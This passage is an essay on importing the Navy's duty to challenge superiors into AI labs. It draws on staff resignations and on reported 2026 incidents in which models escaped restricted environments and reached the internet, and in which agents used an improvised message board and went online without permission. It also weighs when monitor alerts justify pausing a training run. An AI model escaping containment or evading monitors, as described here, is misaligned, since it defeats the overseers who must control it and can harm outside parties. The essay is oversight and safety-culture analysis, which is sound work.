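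Coxon's objection is more like that of a sailor who thinks the submarine should never have left port. Forceful backup does not help that sailor, because it is a duty to correct errors in carrying out the ship's work. A sailor who disapproves of the whole voyage still has to report a leaking valve, and cannot resign at sea. The US military discharges conscientious objectors only if they object to all war, not just to one mission or weapon. The written dissents at Naval Reactors come somewhat closer to what Coxon wanted, because an engineer there can argue against an entire design before anyone builds it.

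The comparison does not hold when it comes to who chooses the course. Elected politicians and the officials under them, not the crew or captain, decide where a submarine goes and what it is for, and a citizen who dislikes their decisions can vote. AI companies largely choose their own course. Coxon complained about this in his fifth post, writing that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". If a decision affects everyone and nobody outside the company has a say in it, it is reasonable to take an objection to the public, though it would not be for a technical dispute, such as one about a valve.

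Staff can sometimes turn an objection to a company's direction into an objection to a specific fault. Coxon asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent model "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". An engineer could ask the same question about a training run due to begin on Monday, name the test that would show enough understanding, and ask the leader of the run to wait for the result. The leader might still refuse, but would have to respond to a specific request.

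### Whether to stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Several people had already left, including David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports.

The case for leaving is strongest for people like Coxon, whose daily work made models more capable. If he had stayed and objected, he would still have spent most of each week speeding up the race. The case is weaker for safety researchers, but their presence may reassure regulators, customers and new recruits more than the state of the research justifies. They may also find it harder to object as time passes. Sharma wrote about the pressure to set values aside, and money adds to that pressure. Nolan reports that Anthropic hoped for a valuation of close to $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public, which would make many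 of its employees rich if nothing delayed the sale.

Hubinger's position suggests the best argument for staying at a lab. If Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence and intends to build it anyway, somebody has to look for a plan, and the most capable models are inside the labs. Only an insider can notice that a monitor has failed and say so before the test is over. Outsiders also rely on insiders to tell them which warnings to believe, and Coxon would have been easier to ignore if everyone who agreed with him had already left.

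Leaving doesn't necessarily slow the race, either. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and in 2021 started what they presented as a more responsible company. By 2026, Coxon was accusing Anthropic of racing too.

However, "if I leave, someone less careful will take my place" is the same argument that Coxon heard at Anthropic about the company itself. Any careful person can use it to justify staying, and any careful company can use it to justify building. Whether it is true depends on how much the person changes what the company does. A head of safety who can veto a training run has a good reason to stay and use the veto. A researcher who has objected several times and cannot name a decision that changed as a result has a much weaker reason to stay. Leike, who was far more senior than most researchers, left OpenAI when he reached that point.

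Nolan reads Coxon's appeal to other researchers as a call to quit as he did, but it could also be a call to stay and bargain. Coxon asked whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", and people can usually bargain over conditions only while they still have work to withhold. Although a single researcher has little bargaining power, a large group may have a lot. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back, and he returned within days. No group of that size is known to have made such a threat over safety.

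## Whether the naval duty could work in an AI lab

On 3 October 2026, two days after the first reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned from the company. He wrote that OpenAI's culture was broken and that AI labs should learn from nuclear plants.

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, making him one of its longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He is not a programmer. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his team's job as explaining to outsiders what the models did and what risks they carried. He therefore knew how OpenAI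 justified each launch but depended on engineers for the raw evidence.

### Robinson's argument and OpenAI's reply

Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's trial-and-error method, called iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. His examples were the attack on Hugging Face and a training run in September that continued for two and a half hours after an alert. He wrote that a place where such things can happen is no place to grow minds that may be smarter than people, according to *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article.

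Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working and did not accuse them of bad faith, but he wrote that OpenAI, sprinting between launches, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He had also never met a colleague who had worked at keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay. He wanted labs to borrow from industries that have such people and, before building much stronger models, to work out how to ensure that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching. He thought the pressure to do this would have to come from outside the companies, and in a later interview he called for regulation like that of nuclear power or aviation.

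OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. There was some evidence for this, as Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that same week after the model had failed its safety tests. But most of the reply listed safeguards that OpenAI was adding after its models had escaped, and Robinson's complaint was that OpenAI always works in that order.

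Nuclear plants have learned from accidents too, including Three Mile Island. Robinson's comparison is still reasonable, because he asked for layers of backup and slow planning that stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. A duty to challenge would be only one of those layers, but it is one of the easiest to try, and a lab could start without waiting for a regulator.

### A broken rule, an odd result and a bad strategy

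How well the duty would work depends on what the speaker is objecting to. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Breach of a written rule | Unexplained observation | Disagreement about strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Nobody monitored half of a test that the rules say must be monitored | A model keeps writing to a file that has nothing to do with its task | The company should not train a stronger model this year |
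| What the speaker can show | The rule and the test log | The file | An argument |
| What would settle it | Repeating the test, or a formally approved exception | An explanation that fits the evidence | Possibly nothing until it is too late |
| Likely time needed | Hours or days | Minutes to weeks | Years |

The naval duty applies almost unchanged when someone in an AI lab breaks a rule. The person challenged can either comply or get someone with authority to approve an exception, and a junior engineer doesn't need to be wiser than the project leader to be right. The main difficulty is that a lab writes its own rules and may leave them vague.

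An unexplained observation is harder to handle because AI models often surprise people. Their output is less predictable than a reactor's coolant temperature, and an engineer who stopped work at every oddity would rarely finish a test. The lab would have to narrow the duty by writing down before each run what it expects the model to do and which surprises must stop the work, such as an attempt to reach the internet.

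OpenAI had such a surprise before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents going online when they were not allowed to. A month later, on-call staff decided that an evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI concedes in its own report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. The staff may have had sensible reasons at the time, and the important signal is easier to pick out afterwards. But under a questioning attitude, they would have needed an explanation for the agents' behaviour before letting the work go on, even if it didn't look serious.

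The duty does not work for disagreements about strategy. Forceful backup requires the speaker to persist until somebody corrects the error, but two well-informed people may never agree on whether there is one. If hundreds of researchers had to keep objecting to the company's plans until it changed them, they would want different changes, and the leaders would soon ignore them all. A written minority opinion suits these disputes better, because the dissenter states the case once and can then accept the decision or leave.

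This result weakens the case for the Navy's approach as a solution, because Robinson's complaint was about strategy. Staff with a strong duty to challenge might have caught the unanswered alert in September, but they could not have made OpenAI slow down.

A company can reduce the problem by making commitments in advance. OpenAI says it will not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. If it published how it measures both their capability and its ability to manage them safely, an engineer could compare the measurements and object that the company was about to break its commitment. Part of a disagreement about strategy would then be about whether the company was following a written rule.

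### An alert that nobody has answered

In this invented example, an engineer starting a shift at 2:10 a.m. notices an alert on a large training run. Forty minutes earlier, the monitoring software recorded the model trying to connect to a computer outside its closed environment. Nobody has answered the alert. The leader of the run has a Friday deadline and wants to keep going, saying that the monitor has been raising false alarms all week.

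Under naval norms, the engineer starts with a question, "Has anyone read the log for this one?" The leader says no, and adds that these alerts are always harmless. The engineer then challenges the leader and recommends a step, "We don't know what this connection was. I recommend we pause the run until I've read the log." The leader has to resolve the concern before continuing. The week's false alarms are relevant, but they do not explain this alert. Two other engineers on the shift heard the conversation and have the same duty to speak up if they think the leader is wrong. If the leader still refuses, someone calls the head of safety, preferably with the leader on the line.

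A training run continues while people argue about it, so the model may be doing more harm in the meantime, whereas the reactor operator could leave the control rods where they were and nothing would happen. A lab that wanted to adopt the naval duty would therefore also have to let the engineer stop the run, as a shipyard's test engineer can stop a reactor test. The run should restart only when both the engineer and the leader are satisfied with the explanation, and they should review the incident the next day without looking for someone to blame.

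The night would go differently under OpenAI's published rules. If this is a priority alert and the automatic pause works, the run has already stopped and the engineer does not need any courage. But if the leader acknowledges the alert and lets the run continue, discussion with colleagues, which the Raising Concerns Policy encourages, has just failed. The engineer can also go to the Compliance team, but the run does not have to stop while the team reviews the concern.

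The engineer's best chance is to ask the head of safety for a veto, or to argue that the closed environment may have a hole, which could force a pause. The leader will probably answer that one more alert from an unreliable monitor doesn't prove there is a hole.

The Navy's system puts the burden on the leader, who must explain the alert in order to continue. In OpenAI's, once somebody has acknowledged the alert, the engineer must find a person willing to overrule the leader, which is much harder to do at two in the morning than explaining the alert.

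In the real incident that Robinson cited, a model in a restricted environment reached the internet on 20 September. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that the kill switch failed. 华尔街见闻 reports that a person stopped the run by hand. It is not known who was on duty, or whether anyone saw the alert and wanted to stop sooner. A lab should have an automatic stop because it is more dependable than a nervous engineer, but that night the lab also needed a person to stop the run.

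OpenAI's restart was closer to naval practice. The company said it would keep training paused until it had confirmed that the gap in its network restrictions was closed and had attacked the system again to look for other gaps (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

### When a challenge is worth a pause

The leader's reluctance is not silly, because pauses cost money. A simple rule is to pause when

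p × H > C

where p is the probability that the fault is real, H is the harm that pausing now would prevent, and C is the cost of the pause. Dividing both sides by H gives the break-even probability, C ÷ H. If the chance of a real fault is higher than that, the pause is worth it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the idle computers and staff cost $100,000 an hour, and reading the log takes two hours, so C is $200,000. If the model is breaking out, continuing will do $50 million of damage, mostly to other companies. The break-even probability is 0.4%, or one in 250, so an engineer who thinks the alert is "probably nothing" can still be right to insist on a pause.

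False alarms change the answer by lowering p. If the monitor raises 100 alerts a month and one is real, p is 1%. Pausing for every alert costs $20 million a month and prevents $50 million of harm. If a badly adjusted monitor raises 400 alerts for the same one real fault, p falls to 0.25%, and pausing every time costs $80 million to prevent $50 million of harm. The leader would then be right to object to pausing for every alert, though not to ignore them all. An engineer could check each log quickly while the run continues, and pause only for the suspicious ones. If this check cost $1,000 an alert, cleared nine-tenths of the false alarms and missed the real fault one time in five, the lab would spend about $8.6 million to prevent $40 million of expected harm. But checking first gives the model a few more minutes to act, which could make it a poor choice if the model can do most of its damage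 in that time.

An objection from someone who has read the log is further evidence about whether an alert is real, and its strength depends on how freely people speak. Three teams using the better monitor, where 1% of alerts are real, illustrate this.

| Team | Objects to real faults | Objects to false alarms | Chance that the fault is real if somebody objects | Chance if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
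| Speaks readily | 80% | 10% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Afraid to speak | 10% | 1% | 9.2% | 0.9% |
| Objects to everything | 100% | 100% | 1% | Never happens |

We can check the top row with 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real faults and 9,900 are false alarms. The team objects to 80 of the real faults and 990 of the false alarms, so about 7.5% of its objections (80 of 1,070) concern real faults. It stays silent about the other 20 real faults and 8,910 false alarms, so about 0.2% of the alerts it lets pass (20 of 8,930) are real faults.

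The last column matters most. With the team that speaks readily, silence brings the risk below the break-even point of 0.4%, so the leader can reasonably carry on. With the frightened team, silence barely lowers the risk, which is still more than twice the break-even point. If each leader pauses only when somebody objects, the benefit after costs over a month of 100 alerts is about $38 million with the first team and about $5 million with the frightened one. The leader of the frightened team would do better to pause for every alert, which brings $30 million. If a lab pushes the duty so hard that people object to everything, the leader learns nothing from their objections. Derek Meier's rule that a mere suspicion is enough to speak up therefore works only if people look into things before they object, or quickly drop an objection when they hear a good answer.

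A late response can cost far more than an early check. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). At the invented rate of $100,000 an hour, a pause that long would cost $26.4 million, as much as 132 two-hour checks. Some of that pause was unavoidable, since the hole in the network restrictions would have needed fixing even if someone had found it earlier.

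The weak point in the calculation is H, because the person deciding may count only part of the harm. If the lab expects to bear $2 million of the $50 million, its break-even probability is 10%, and it will reject pauses that would be well worth it for everyone else. The formula also doesn't help much with decisions about strategy. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% will find almost any pause worthwhile, while a colleague who puts it near zero will not, and neither can check their estimate against logged data.

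### Differences between a submarine and a lab

Engineers set the temperature and pressure limits of a naval reactor before the watch begins, and the operator and the officer both accept them. Labs have no such exact limits for a model's behaviour. They can't yet say what test result would show that a model will behave when nobody is watching, and Robinson wants them to develop the science to do so. They can, however, set exact limits for the equipment around a model, based on whether the monitor is running, whether the network is open, and whether somebody answered the alert within ten minutes. OpenAI's escape in September was an ordinary failure of this kind, so the lack of a deeper science is a poor excuse for not having the duty where this equipment is concerned.

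A lab's lack of an outside authority is harder to make up for. A reactor operator's objection can go past the captain to Naval Reactors, which has little stake in whether one submarine leaves port on time. In a lab, it can go no higher than the board. OpenAI improved its board in one respect on 9 September, when Paul Christiano, who once led its alignment research, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the Safety and Security Committee. 华尔街见闻 reports that Robinson's essay quoted Christiano's warning of a serious risk that people could irreversibly lose control of AI very soon. Christiano would probably give an objector a fair hearing, but the committee still belongs to the company.

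Submariners, like pilots, can also be hurt by their own crew's mistakes, while a lab's mistakes mostly hurt strangers. Lab staff can care deeply about those strangers, and several have given up fortunes for them. But a duty that applies to everyone can't depend on someone that committed being present.

The freedom to resign has mixed effects on speaking up. A sailor cannot walk off a submarine, so the crew has to settle its arguments. An AI researcher with other job offers can be blunter than a sailor, which ought to help. But the most worried people are also the most likely to leave, and each departure makes it easier for the remaining team to agree. On 10 September Robinson was advertising for someone to edit safety documents at OpenAI, and less than a month later he had left.

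Equity and commercial rivalry both discourage delay. A sailor earns the same whether the submarine sails on Monday or Tuesday, though a bad evaluation from the captain can hurt a career. In a lab, a delayed launch may reduce the value of the equity held by everybody in the room, including the objector. A six-month pause could let a competitor overtake the lab, so rivalry is a serious obstacle to one, but it is a weak reason not to spend two hours reading a log.

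AI labs keep secrets, as the Navy does, so secrecy alone does not stop people from challenging their superiors. But if a lab restricts a project to a few people, the colleague who would recognise that a log is strange may not have permission to open it. The lab could fix this by giving a few safety staff, chosen in advance, access to everything.

The lack of an outside authority seems the most serious of these differences. A determined company could write exact rules for its equipment, widen access to its logs and stop tying bonuses to launch dates, but it can't make itself independent of its own interests. That is why Robinson's call for regulation is stronger than his call to hire people from nuclear plants.

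### Why the habit will be hard to build

David Manheim, a researcher on risks from AI, has argued that safety culture is worth having because other safety measures depend on it. Audits help people who care about safety, but people who don't care turn audits and standards into box-ticking, or cheat, as car companies did on emissions tests. The leader in the alert example who acknowledges the alert without reading it is treating a safety measure as box-ticking.

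Manheim doubts that AI companies will build such a culture easily. A safety culture usually starts from agreement about the risks, and people in AI disagree about what they are. Other industries maintain their culture through checklists and exercises for dangers that workers meet all the time, but many of AI's dangers are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people. The field also took its habits from universities, where few researchers worry about the risks of their work, and from start-ups that prize speed. Cultures are hard to change once formed, and Manheim thinks the companies are not hiring people who care about safety culture.

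The escapes of 2026 weakened part of this argument. They gave labs present dangers to practise on, and people who disagree about extinction can agree that a model should not break into another company. A lab could plant a false alert in a training run, have the leader dismiss it, and see whether anyone objects. Manheim thought AI lacked checklist-style exercises of this kind. The drill would measure what people do rather than what they say in a survey. Staff would need to know that such drills happen, or they would feel tricked.

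His comparison may also be too favorable to other industries. He says airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals treat safety as critical and will stop everything for it. But many pilots and nurses say they have kept quiet about a danger, so a lab need not match an ideal that those industries have not reached either.

Manheim suggests looking systematically for future risks, having people attack the systems to find weaknesses, and bringing in auditors. He admits that audits work best where people already care, which sounds circular, but he adds that an audit can make it common knowledge that a company is unsafe. Staff who privately thought the monitoring was poor would then know that their colleagues knew it too, and would find it easier to say so.

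### Objections to copying the military

A lab that adopts the Navy's duty to challenge superiors might also adopt military obedience. Researchers are used to arguing with their bosses, and they might argue less if a company gave them ranks, formal speech and a chain of command. A lab can avoid this by copying only what the Navy requires of the listener. For example, a rule that the leader must explain an alert before continuing does not require a military hierarchy. Airlines and hospitals have taught civilians to challenge their superiors, although with mixed results.

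A duty to speak implies a penalty for silence, and penalties can make people hide what they saw. An engineer who ignores an alert at midnight and realizes by morning what it meant has a reason to pretend they never noticed it. The naval cheating cases went on partly for this reason. A lab could reduce this risk by punishing leaders who proceed before a concern has been answered, and by treating late reports leniently. This would weaken the duty somewhat, but that seems acceptable because people in labs already have enough reasons to be afraid.

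Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether speaking up contributes much to the Navy's safety record. Navy reactors are stable and give the crew time to talk, but an AI agent can do a lot of damage during a two-minute conversation. A lab that copied the Navy's conversations without similarly stable equipment would miss the more important part. This objection is largely right, so automatic stops and closed networks should come first. But it doesn't justify doing without the duty, because stops fail, and the calculation above suggests that challenges are worthwhile even if they are rarely right.

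People like Jacob Coxon could object that a lab whose staff correct every small error might become very good at building something nobody should build, and that its reputation for care might reassure the public. Forceful backup doesn't answer this objection. The best available reply is that lab staff who report faults plainly also produce the evidence a government would need to stop the larger project, provided someone outside the lab sees it.

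### The challenges that nobody hears about

The public record is a very biased guide to whether challenging superiors already works in AI labs, because reporters seldom hear about challenges that succeed quietly. Suppose staff at one lab make 200 challenges in a year, and leaders resolve 190 properly and brush off ten. Reporters hear about five of the ten, because angry staff are more likely to talk, and about one of the 190. The public then knows of six challenges, five of which failed, even though 95% of all the challenges succeeded.

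The record would also miss an engineer who noticed a fault, said nothing and got lucky, so we can't assume that the unrecorded cases are all good news. Some of these silences may be more worrying than the public quarrels, because the people who quarrelled at least spoke up.

Labs could correct both errors using records they should already have. For each serious alert, a lab could publish when somebody answered it, whether anyone asked for a pause, who decided, and what the log showed in the end, with names and technical details removed. These records would show the cases where an alert turned out to be real but nobody objected.
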